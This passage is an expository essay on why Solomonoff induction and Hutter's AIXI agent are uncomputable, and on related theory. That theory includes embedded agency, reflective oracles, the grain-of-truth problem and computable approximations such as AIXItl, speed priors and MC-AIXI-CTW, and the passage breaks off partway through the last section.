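# The Uncomputability of AIXI and Solomonoff Induction as a Problem for Theories of Agents

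## What are Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and why can no computer run them?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, set it out in papers of 1960 and 1964. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. The agent learns about its surroundings by a version of Solomonoff induction and then takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Both describe what learning would look like with no limits on computing power. No computer, however large or fast, can carry out either one, but theorists of agents have used them as a reference point since their introduction.

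### The Solomonoff prior

A Turing machine is an abstract computer that follows a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. For anything a computer can calculate, there is a Turing machine that can calculate it, and a single universal machine can imitate any other if its input begins with a description of that machine. There are some problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. If a program could do this, one could write a second program that ran this checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted.

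A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to each hypothesis. After each observation, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the weights add up to one. This procedure does not determine the prior. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the usual view in philosophy that no prior suits all circumstances, because each carries assumptions that fit some worlds and fail in others. Solomonoff proposed a single prior to cover every world that a program could describe.

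Take a universal machine U that reads its input in one direction, writes its output in one direction and never erases. Toss a fair coin for each input bit. The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summing over the programs p for which U's output begins with x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. Coin tosses produce any particular 10-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The sum counts a program only up to the bit that completes x, so it does not count longer inputs that merely extend that program. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, so it gets far more probability than a patternless string of the same length, which a program can produce only by listing its bits. Solomonoff induction uses M to predict the next bit, giving a 1 after x the probability M(x1)/M(x).

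Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. A program that prints x and then nothing more contributes to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so the probabilities of the two continuations can add up to less than one. This missing probability causes a good deal of trouble for AIXI.

M predicts well because it dominates every hypothesis μ in its range, meaning that there is a fixed positive weight w such that M(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for all strings x. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) derives this weight from the machine U. If a 10-bit prefix makes U imitate another machine T, the coin tosses begin with that prefix with probability 2⁻¹⁰, and U then prints whatever T would print on the remaining tosses. So M(x) is at least 2⁻¹⁰ times the probability that T prints x on random input. The hypotheses M covers are the lower semicomputable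 ones. A program can approximate their probabilities from below with estimates that only rise, but there is no way to tell how far the estimates are from the true values.

Dominance limits how much worse M can predict than μ. Suppose a forecaster loses −log₂ p bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability p, so that it loses nothing if p was 1, 1 bit if p was ½, and 10 bits if p was 1/1,024. Probabilities along a sequence multiply, so the losses add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole sequence x. M's total loss minus μ's is then log₂(μ(x)/M(x)), which is at most log₂(1/w) because dominance keeps μ(x)/M(x) at or below 1/w. M therefore loses at most 10 bits more than a hypothesis of weight 2⁻¹⁰ on any sequence, whatever its length or source. If the hypothesis predicts each symbol with certainty and is always right, M can give the true symbol a probability of ½ or less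 at most ten times.

Ten bits is not much, but the weight depends on the choice of universal machine. Sterkenburg points out that, for any given string, this choice can change M's value by any factor. Solomonoff accepted this dependence, and in his 2003 lecture *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning* he treated the choice of machine as a way to include prior knowledge.

### From prediction to action

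Hutter's agent has to act as well as predict. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule giving the probability of each next percept from the history and the latest action. A mixture ξ over environments takes the place of M:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The sum runs over every lower semicomputable environment ν, and the weight w(ν) is 2 to the power of minus the length of ν's shortest program. The double bar separates the percepts, which ν predicts, from the actions, which it takes as given. In the notation of Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, slightly simplified, AIXI then chooses

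aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] · ξ(eₜ…eₘ | history, aₜ…aₘ)

The γs are discount factors with a finite sum, and m is the horizon, which is either a fixed lifetime or taken to infinity. One evaluates the formula from right to left. For each possible action at the last step, one averages the total reward over the possible percepts, then keeps the action with the highest average. One then repeats this for the step before, using the best continuation already found.

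The alternation matters because later actions may depend on earlier percepts. Suppose that one of two boxes holds a reward of 1, each with probability ½, and that the agent has two steps but may open only one box. Opening a box immediately has an expected reward of ½. Looking first earns nothing in that step but shows the agent which box to open next, so it has an expected reward of 1. The agent needs no separate instruction to gather information, because the averaging already includes the value of looking.

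### The sequence that defeats M

If some program computed M, one could write a second program, D, that at each step computes M's forecast and prints a symbol to which M gives probability ½ or less. Such a symbol always exists, since the two probabilities add up to at most one. D's output is a computable sequence, so one of M's hypotheses predicts it perfectly. Suppose this hypothesis has weight 2⁻¹⁰. M gives D's first symbol a probability of at most ½, the first two at most ¼, and the first eleven at most 2⁻¹¹, or 1/2,048. But by dominance, M must give those eleven symbols a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024. This is a contradiction, so no program computes M.

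*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the proof in this form for any weight. A real D would be longer than 10 bits, but this only delays the contradiction, which comes at symbol n + 1 for a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A program can compute such probabilities only to a chosen precision, so D may sometimes print a symbol to which M gives slightly more than ½. This does not remove the contradiction, because even 0.53 to the eleventh power is less than 1/1,024.

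The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the older form of the argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define by formula how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs it as a conflict between two conditions that a formula for inductive reasoning should meet. The first is that, for any computable pattern, the probability the formula gives to the next case should rise above ½ after enough confirming cases and stay there. The second is that the formula should be computable, because otherwise nobody could follow it. For any formula that meets the second condition, Putnam built a pattern on which it fails the first, by making each new case the opposite of the one the formula rates more probable. He concluded that there could be no "cleverest possible" learning machine.

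Putnam's argument did not persuade Carnap. One of Putnam's sample patterns had red objects at exactly the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish it, so a formula meant to capture those methods had to be able to establish it too. He also thought that his argument didn't apply to science itself, because scientists keep a list of the hypotheses proposed so far and adopt the first one that fits the data. Sterkenburg counters that the argument applies to this method as it does to Carnap's formula once someone specifies the method fully, including how hypotheses get onto the list.

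Solomonoff, who developed his system independently of Putnam, accepted the mathematics. In *Main Points of Algorithmic Probability*, Solomonoff (1985) states that any complete method, meaning one that will discover any regularity a program could describe, must be incomputable. In the 2003 lecture, he called incomputability "not a Bug but a Feature" and compared M with √2, which fractions can approximate as closely as one likes but never equal. He acknowledged that each approximation to √2 has a known limit on its error, whereas nobody can ever have a useful limit for approximations to M. He thought this was no loss for almost all applications, because one can check how well an approximation predicts actual data.

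Sterkenburg is not persuaded. Anyone who works with approximations has to stop refining at some point and make a forecast. If a program can decide when to stop, then it and the approximation together form an ordinary computable predictor, which some D defeats. If no program can, then M was never attainable. This argument seems right about universality, but it doesn't refute Solomonoff's more modest point that a given approximation may predict well on the data people care about.

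### An environment that pays for disobedience

This does not by itself show that AIXI is uncomputable. Many different beliefs can lead to the same choices, so a program might in principle reproduce AIXI's choices without computing the mixture. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable using an environment that does to AIXI what D does to M.

Suppose a program computes AIXI's policy. An environment μ can then run that program alongside the agent and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's output. From the first mismatch onward, μ gives a reward of 1 at every step. Since μ is computable, it has positive weight in AIXI's mixture, say 2⁻¹⁰.

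In μ, AIXI follows its own policy, so it receives 0 every time. A Bayesian mixture that includes the true environment learns to predict the results of the agent's own behaviour, so the reward AIXI expects from following the policy falls towards 0 and eventually drops below 2⁻¹⁰. But μ has predicted every percept so far with certainty, so its weight is still at least 2⁻¹⁰. Departing from the policy in μ earns the full reward of 1 from then on, so the expected value of departing is at least 2⁻¹⁰, which is more than that of following the policy. AIXI by definition takes the action with the highest expected value, so it would have to depart from its own policy. This contradiction shows that no program computes AIXI's policy, which also means that AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class.

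The proof holds for every universal machine, whether the agent has an infinite discounted horizon or a finite lifetime. For any single lifetime of m steps, the task is trivially computable, because the agent has only finitely many policies and some finite table lists the best one. But no program can take m as input and produce the right table for every m.

AIXI's uncomputability comes more from learning than from planning. Suppose an agent already knew the true environment as a computable rule that never stops producing percepts. With a computable discount, it could compute an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose expected value is always within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. It would only need to look ahead until the remaining rewards were too small to matter.

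### Degrees of uncomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks uncomputable quantities by how far they are from being computable. For example, if M(x) exceeds ⅓, a program that runs all other programs in parallel and adds up the successes will confirm this after some finite number of steps k, but otherwise it will run forever. Claims of this form, "there is a k such that…", make up the first level. A claim of the form "for every n there is a k such that…" is harder because checking finitely many values of n cannot confirm it. Each further alternation of "there is" and "for every" adds a level. A quantity is limit computable if a program's successive guesses converge on it, even if there is no way to tell when they are close. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to guide practical research. If a quantity is not limit computable, an ordinary computer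 cannot even converge on it without an oracle, an imaginary device that answers halting questions.

Leike and Hutter place the versions of Solomonoff's prior as follows.

| Quantity | Status | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| M(x) | Lower semicomputable, not computable | A program that has not yet printed x may still do so |
| M(xy)/M(x), the probability that y follows x | Limit computable, not lower semicomputable | Estimates of both the top and the bottom keep rising |
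| M without programs of finite output | Not limit computable, for specific universal machines | One must tell whether a program goes on printing forever |

The middle row matters most because prediction uses the conditional probability. As the estimates of the numerator and denominator rise, their ratio can move either way. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that one cannot do better. If estimates of the conditional probability only ever rose towards the true value, a program could print 1s until the estimate of M's probability for another 1 passed ½, then print a 0, and repeat. The wait would always end, because M's probability for another 1 would approach 1 on an unbroken run of 1s. The program would therefore produce a computable sequence that M mispredicts infinitely often, which contradicts the loss bound. Admitting all limit computable predictors as competitors does not restore a universal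 one, because D's construction works again with a halting oracle, and again at every level above.

M's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one because some programs stop printing. The third row comes from trying to fix this by discarding those programs. Solomonoff instead rescaled the probabilities so that they add up to one, and the result is still limit computable.

AIXI adds two difficulties of its own, the first of which is ties between actions. If two actions have different values, good enough estimates will eventually show which is higher. If the values are exactly equal, the estimates stay close together forever, but no finite number of them can prove equality. The agent could take either action without loss, but determining that they are tied can move the problem up a whole level of the hierarchy. An agent that only needs to be ε-optimal avoids this problem.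 It can round its value estimates to a finite grid and take the action with the highest rounded value, without resolving near-ties.

The other difficulty is Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite horizon, which Leike and Hutter call iterative. It adds up the rewards of every history that lasts until step m, then takes the limit as m goes to infinity. This excludes any history in which the environment stops producing percepts, along with any reward the agent had already collected in it, so the definition in effect conditions on surviving forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues with no further reward. The iterative agent chooses the second action. The definition also makes value harder to compute, because the total can rise or fall as m grows, so the limit over m adds another "for every".

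Their recursive definition counts each reward when it arrives, multiplied by the probability of getting that far. Rewards are never negative, so a longer horizon can only add to the sum, and a program can approximate the sum from below. The value is then a ratio of two quantities that can each be approximated from below, like M's conditional probability, so it is also limit computable. The agent's choice of action is limit computable too if the action only has to be within ε of optimal, which avoids the problem of ties.

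Limit computable functions are Δ₂ in the arithmetical hierarchy. Δ₃ functions are limit computable given an oracle for the halting problem, and Δ₄ is one level higher.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative value, infinite discounted horizon | In Δ₄; not limit computable for some universal machines | In Δ₃; not limit computable for some universal machines and some ε |
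| Iterative value, finite lifetime | In Δ₃; limit computability not settled | Limit computable |
| Recursive value, either horizon | In Δ₃; limit computability not settled | Limit computable |

The claim in the abstract of *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI "is not limit computable" therefore depends on the first row. Only plain uncomputability holds for every version of exactly optimal AIXI on every universal machine.

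Even in the favourable cases, convergence in the limit gives no error bound at any finite time. One can stop the program at any point and read off an action, which will be within ε of optimal if the program has run long enough, but there is no way to tell whether it has. In general, no method can compute how long is enough, because a program could then run for that long and output the action, and the policy would be computable, which it is not.

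Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines even a nearly optimal agent is uncomputable, because its choices would solve the halting problem. Their proof uses an environment that behaves like the mixture ξ until a string of observations specifies a program. One action then gives a certain reward of ½, while the other gives 1 if the program halts and otherwise ends the environment. They choose the universal machine so that this environment has about half the weight, which makes the two actions differ in value by at least 1/8. An agent within 1/9 of optimal must therefore choose the better action, which reveals whether the program halts.

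## Why does it matter that AIXI cannot be part of the world it models?

In *Embedded World-Models* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, object that AIXI defines rationality only by constructing an agent far larger than the environment it has to learn about. This objection is separate from AIXI's uncomputability, since they are happy to use idealisations that no machine could run when theorists can learn from them about machines that do run.

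Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare an agent outside its world to a man playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only with the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. They call such agents dualistic, and AIXI is one. A program can at least approximate each environment in AIXI's mixture from below, but no program computes AIXI, so the agent consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its world.

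An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as having four features: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and its parts resemble the parts of everything else.

Their argument about learning is that an agent inside the world has no room for a fully detailed model of it, because that model would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent. A computer with a billion bits of memory would need all of them just to record the state of that memory. The agent's hypotheses therefore don't include the true world, so realizability fails.

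### What survives without realizability

The loss bound still holds, because it doesn't depend on what produces the sequence. AIXI's predictions do about as well as those of any computable predictor even if the world is uncomputable, so MIRI rejects the common description of AIXI as assuming a computable world.

Predicting almost as well as the best hypothesis may be of little use if all the hypotheses are wrong. Suppose a forecaster considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that heads has probability ¾ or that it has probability ¼, and gives them equal weight. The coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. The odds therefore rise and fall forever, and the forecaster keeps swinging from near certainty in one hypothesis to near certainty in the other. Most of the time, it gives heads a probability close to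 ¾ or ¼, though heads comes up half the time. Its total loss is never more than 1 bit greater than the better hypothesis's, as the bound guarantees. But both hypotheses lose about 1.21 bits per toss in the long run, while a forecaster that always said ½ would lose 1.

Solomonoff induction would have no trouble with this coin, since a fair coin is one of its hypotheses. The example shows what can happen when the truth is not among a mixture's hypotheses. The posterior need not settle, the probabilities need not match the frequencies, and estimates of averages can be badly wrong. The MIRI essay adds that the agent may estimate hidden variables badly and fail to identify causal structure. A hypothesis gains weight by predicting what the agent observes, so one that is wrong about the causes of those observations can still end up with the most weight.

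The known guarantees about AIXI's actions also require realizability. AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward when the environment is drawn at random from its own mixture, but this follows almost directly from its definition. A stronger result covers a variant that uses Thompson sampling. From time to time, this agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Its performance approaches the best possible in any environment that behaves like a Turing machine with coin tosses. Nobody knows whether AIXI acts well when the true environment has no weight in its mixture. The loss bound can't settle this, because it covers only the percepts that the agent receives. To choose an action, the agent must also predict the results of actions it doesn't take, and it may never find out that those predictions were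 wrong.

### The road and the second AIXI

More memory would not remove every obstacle. Suppose someone wants to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and deliberately choose a different route. The map will be wrong however much the mapmaker knows about the builders, because it is part of the world it describes, and changing the map changes where the road goes. The same problem arises with the sequence constructed to make M's predictions fail and the environment that rewards AIXI for disobedience.

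Other agents create this situation even when they aren't trying to defy anyone's model. If both players in rock-paper-scissors could predict each other, both would win, which is impossible. Game theorists resolve this with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. In the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium, each player chooses each move with probability ⅓. But this solution assumes the players already know how their opponents behave, and an agent like AIXI is supposed to learn this from experience.

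The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game come to play close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive weight from the start to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is called the grain of truth. For a single learner, realizability may be unrealistic, but one can usually assume it without contradiction. With several learners, the assumption may be contradictory, because each player's best strategy depends on beliefs about players who are reasoning about that player.

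When two AIXIs share an environment, each is part of the other's environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an environment containing an AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so it is not in AIXI's mixture. Neither agent therefore has a grain of truth, meaning that neither one's mixture includes its true environment. Neither can represent the other, and for the same reason neither can represent a world that contains itself. Adding the missing strategy to the mixture does not solve this, because once the first agent includes the second agent's strategy in its hypotheses, its own best strategy may change. The second agent must then add that new strategy, which may change the second agent's best strategy in turn. A solution needs a class of strategies that already contains the best strategies for agents whose hypotheses come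 from that class.

### Letting AIXI predict its own actions

The most obvious repair is to apply ordinary Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts, instead of taking the actions as given. The agent would then learn about its own behaviour as it learns about everything else. Theorists have usually assumed that this fails, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to prove it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

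The resulting agent, joint AIXI, updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as on percepts. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one assigns the agent's next action a probability of 0.9 while the other assigns it 0.1. In joint AIXI, taking that action shifts their weights to 0.9 and 0.1 before any percept arrives, whereas in AIXI the weights stay equal.

Joint AIXI is still outside its own hypothesis class, because it picks the action with the highest expected value instead of drawing its actions from the distribution it uses to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about what those actions would be, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. Their example is about the simplest environment possible, where action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns 0. Along any sequence of actions, AIXI's mixture gives the true rewards a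 total probability at least as high as the weight of this environment, so its total loss is bounded. But for some sequences, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives the true rewards falls to zero, so its total loss grows without limit and it never reliably learns that the reward equals the action.

The failure depends on the missing probability in Solomonoff's prior. When Wyeth and Hutter applied Solomonoff's rescaling, the mixture learned every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even when an adversary chose the actions. So in the copying environment, the original mixture repeatedly gives weight to the possibility that no further percept will come, rather than continuing to predict the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open.

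It is also unknown whether joint AIXI fails when it chooses its own actions. The harmful sequences are all uncomputable, and the agent's policy may never produce one. The common claim that the obvious repair fails has therefore been proved only for an agent whose actions someone else selects.

### Reflective oracles

The main fix gives the agent and its environment the same uncomputable device. An oracle that answers halting questions about ordinary programs cannot answer them about programs that use the oracle. Those questions require a stronger oracle, and programs that use the stronger oracle require one that is stronger still. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described an oracle that answers questions about programs that use it.

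A query to this oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a number p. It asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. T may toss coins, and it may query the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if, for every T and x, there is a number q such that

P(T outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0)

and the oracle answers yes whenever p is below q and no whenever p is above q. When p equals q, it may answer at random. If T always produces an output, the two bounds coincide and q is the true probability. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, then q can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The oracle in effect shares out the probability of running forever between the two outputs.

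Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always output 1. The oracle must give a definite answer whenever the probability is not ½, so only ½ is consistent. At ½ the oracle is allowed to toss a fair coin, which makes the program output 1 half the time. MIRI presents this as the answer to the road problem, with the oracle randomising wherever a definite forecast would make itself false.

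*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent can also use the oracle to choose its actions. Suppose actions A and B have values V(A) and V(B) between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs A with probability ½(V(A) − V(B) + 1) and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds ½. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes A. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer either way, but ties are not a problem because both actions are optimal. So if a program with the oracle can compute the environment's probabilities, another such program can act optimally in that environment, and the agent is no longer more powerful than the world around it.

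Reflective AIXI is the version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these programs to build a large class of environments with a grain of truth. They also proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, and that agents using Thompson sampling converge to approximately best replies in unknown games. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, describe it as the first solution to the grain of truth problem, but say it did not correctly state or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players.

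Wyeth and colleagues answer this with a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy, as well as optimal strategies for Bayesian players who believe their opponents' strategies come from the class. In a known repeated game, such players come to play close to a Nash equilibrium. In an unknown game, players using Thompson sampling come to play approximately best replies, even if they start out unaware that the other players exist. With a suitable oracle, all these strategies are limit computable.

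Earlier theorists had proved that results like this were impossible under certain conditions, and the way around one of these proofs depends heavily on the oracle. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A rational player randomises only if both sides have exactly the same expected value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that slight random changes to the rewards would almost certainly destroy such ties. The players would then stop randomising and either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the rewards. They add that the oracle determines how programs that run forever are completed, which influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. This reply is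 consistent, but it requires every player to use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify that assumption for people.

### Universes that contain their agents

Reflective AIXI still models the agent and the environment separately. Meulemans and colleagues replace these models with a mixture over "universes", each of which is a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Joint AIXI uses the same idea, but here the agent's hypotheses include a universe that contains the agent itself. The agent's predictions therefore converge to the truth in any universe in the mixture.

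They build such agents in two ways, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own mixture over programs, which can query that same oracle. The new oracle does not assign outputs to programs that run forever, so it stays closer to Solomonoff induction. But all agents must share one prior, and a program must fix a limit on its queries before it produces each symbol. This rules out planning over an infinite horizon, although the agent can look further ahead as time goes on.

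Since these agents treat their own actions as evidence, they can behave differently from AIXI. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence of its twin's choice may judge cooperation best. An agent that reasons this way may also believe that departing from its usual policy would be evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It then never departs from that policy and never learns otherwise. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs under which the agent would judge that policy optimal. A grain of truth therefore does not guarantee good actions, even though it guarantees good predictions along the path the agent takes.

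Their agents are uncomputable and must all share an oracle, which gives them what the paper calls "precomputed consistency". Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations will probably no longer satisfy the grain-of-truth assumption. Even the 2026 optimality proof for AIQI, an agent that learns without a model of its environment, needs this assumption.

### Does "embedded" mean "limited"?

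Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, mainly because some reflective oracles are limit computable. They consider unbounded computation its one serious limitation, though they also say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. For MIRI, that limitation leaves much of the problem unsolved. An agent with unlimited processing power knows every consequence of its beliefs, which no embedded agent does. Limit computability does not help much here because it gives no bound on the error of an approximation.

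Critics reply that reflective AIXI is already embedded, because it and the other agents in its world have the same computing power and can model one another. Since it also learns by ordinary Bayesian updating, they consider it a counterexample to the MIRI essay's statement that "Embedded agents are non-Bayesian." On this view, limited resources are a separate problem, which dualistic agents can also have. For example, a chess program may have only one second per move even though it is not part of the game it models.

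The critics also deny that a part must be smaller than the whole. They are right about infinite collections, since the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers, yet the two can be paired off one to one. A finite program can also contain a complete description of itself, as the contrary program does when it queries the oracle about its own output. The MIRI essay allows that an agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, but be able to work out only roughly what follows. The argument from size therefore rules out a finite agent that tracks every detail of its world, but not one that stores a short, correct description and lacks the computation to work out what it predicts.

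This supports the critics' claim that the two problems are separate, and reflective AIXI shows that an agent can solve one without the other. But reflective AIXI has only some of the features on Demski and Garrabrant's list. It is made of the same stuff as its world and can reason about itself, but it still exchanges actions and percepts through fixed channels, and it has all the memory and computing time it needs. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), where in the most extreme version the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that anything useful about intelligence follows from so few assumptions, and MIRI objects that the theory measures an agent's intelligence from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer outside the universe.

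Part of the disagreement is about what a theory of embedded agents is for. Reflective AIXI describes, without contradiction, ideal reasoning for an agent among equally powerful agents, but it offers no standard for judging whether a robot uses its limited memory and time well.

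## How far do computable approximations of AIXI get?

Hutter designed a computable agent, AIXItl, to do at least as well as any program that has at most l bits and takes at most t steps to choose each action. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) rejects the obvious design, which keeps only the environments that a program within these limits can compute, because the agent would still plan by working through every possible future. It would beat chess programs that do the same kind of exhaustive search in a reasonable time, but those programs play very badly.

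AIXItl therefore searches through agents instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward at every step. AIXItl follows the candidate with the highest estimate, so without a safeguard it would choose programs that overestimate their reward. To prevent this, AIXItl admits a program only if it finds a proof that the program's estimate never exceeds its true expected reward under AIXI's mixture. No program can compute that expected reward, but programs can approximate it from below, which makes it possible to prove that some estimates don't exceed it.

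Before its first action, AIXItl generates every string of a chosen length, checks which ones are proofs of this kind, and keeps the programs of at most l bits that have such a proof. At each step, it runs all of these programs on the history so far. If a program hasn't produced an output after t computation steps, its estimate counts as 0. AIXItl then takes the action of the program with the highest estimate, which may change from one step to the next.

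There can be about 2^l candidates, so choosing one action takes about 2^l × t steps. For l = 100 bits, enough to store twelve letters of text, 2^l is about 10³⁰. A computer that ran a billion candidates per second would need about 40 trillion years per action. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

The guarantee is also weaker than it appears, because it compares programs by their estimates of reward rather than the reward they earn. A program that acts very well but can't justify a high estimate in time will lose to a mediocre program that can. So will a program whose estimates are sound but have no short proof. Hutter concedes that AIXItl seems to have moved the problem of AI to a different level without solving it in practice.

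### Penalising slow programs

AIXI ignores how long its hypotheses take to run. Hutter's example is decryption. A short program can decrypt a message by finding the prime factors of the public key, so AIXI would need very little data to learn the task, even though that program would be hopelessly slow on a large key. In 2002, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it alongside a variant of their own:

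S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), summing over the programs p that output x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit of length, so a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps counts as much as a 15-bit program that runs for 32. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior differs only in penalising length twice as heavily, with 2^(−2|p|) in place of 2^(−|p|).

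Dividing by time makes S computable. Programs that take more than T steps to print x can add at most 1/T in total, so running every program for T steps approximates S to within 1/T. Bounding the error this way is impossible for M, because a program that is still running might later print x and add its full weight.

But this takes an enormous amount of computation. For a string of n bits, S(x) can be as small as about 2^(−n), so T must be about 2^n for the error to be small in comparison. That means running about 2^T programs, or about 10³⁰⁸ even for 10 bits. Schmidhuber's prior penalizes length more heavily, so long programs matter less and the time falls from doubly exponential in n to exponential.

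S still predicts well. Suppose a 10-bit program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps. S gives those symbols a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰/n², so its total loss is at most 10 + 2 log₂ n bits. That is 30 bits for the first 1,024 symbols and about 50 for the first million. Each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit to the loss, so S makes at most about 50 mistakes in a million symbols. M's loss would never exceed 10 bits. Filan and colleagues also prove that S learns random sequences if a program can estimate their probabilities quickly. They could not prove this for Schmidhuber's prior.

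No program can compute either prior in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of n. The proof again uses a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the one forecast. If the forecasts took polynomial time to compute, so would this sequence, and the prior would have to learn it after relatively few mistakes. But the forecast is wrong at every symbol. Computing each prior therefore takes more time in the worst case than computing the sequences it can learn. Similarly, M is uncomputable because it can learn every computable sequence.

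Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a similar limit applies to the length of a predictor. Suppose a computable predictor of k bits can learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits produces. Another program can run this predictor and print the opposite of each forecast. That program is k + c bits long, where c is a small constant for the extra instructions. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence, so k + c must be greater than n. A computable predictor that can learn all sequences up to a given complexity must therefore be at least about as complex as those sequences.

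A short predictor must therefore miss some sequences that have short descriptions, and the methods above miss those that take too long to compute. AIXItl's code is short because it only has to specify l, t and the length of the proofs. A program built to make it fail would also be short, but would take far longer than t per step, so AIXItl does not cover it.

### An agent that runs

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) gave up universality to build an agent that ran on an ordinary workstation. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps AIXI's division into learning and planning but uses a feasible substitute for each.

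The agent learns by context-tree weighting, which replaces the mixture over all environments. It writes its history as bits and predicts each new bit from the most recent ones, up to a limit of between 32 and 96 bits depending on the game. Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies how many recent bits matter in each case. One tree might use only the last bit when it is 1, but the last two when it is 0. For each such context, the agent counts the zeros and ones that followed. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it gives the next bit a probability of (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) of being 1, which is 0.875 after three ones and no zeros.

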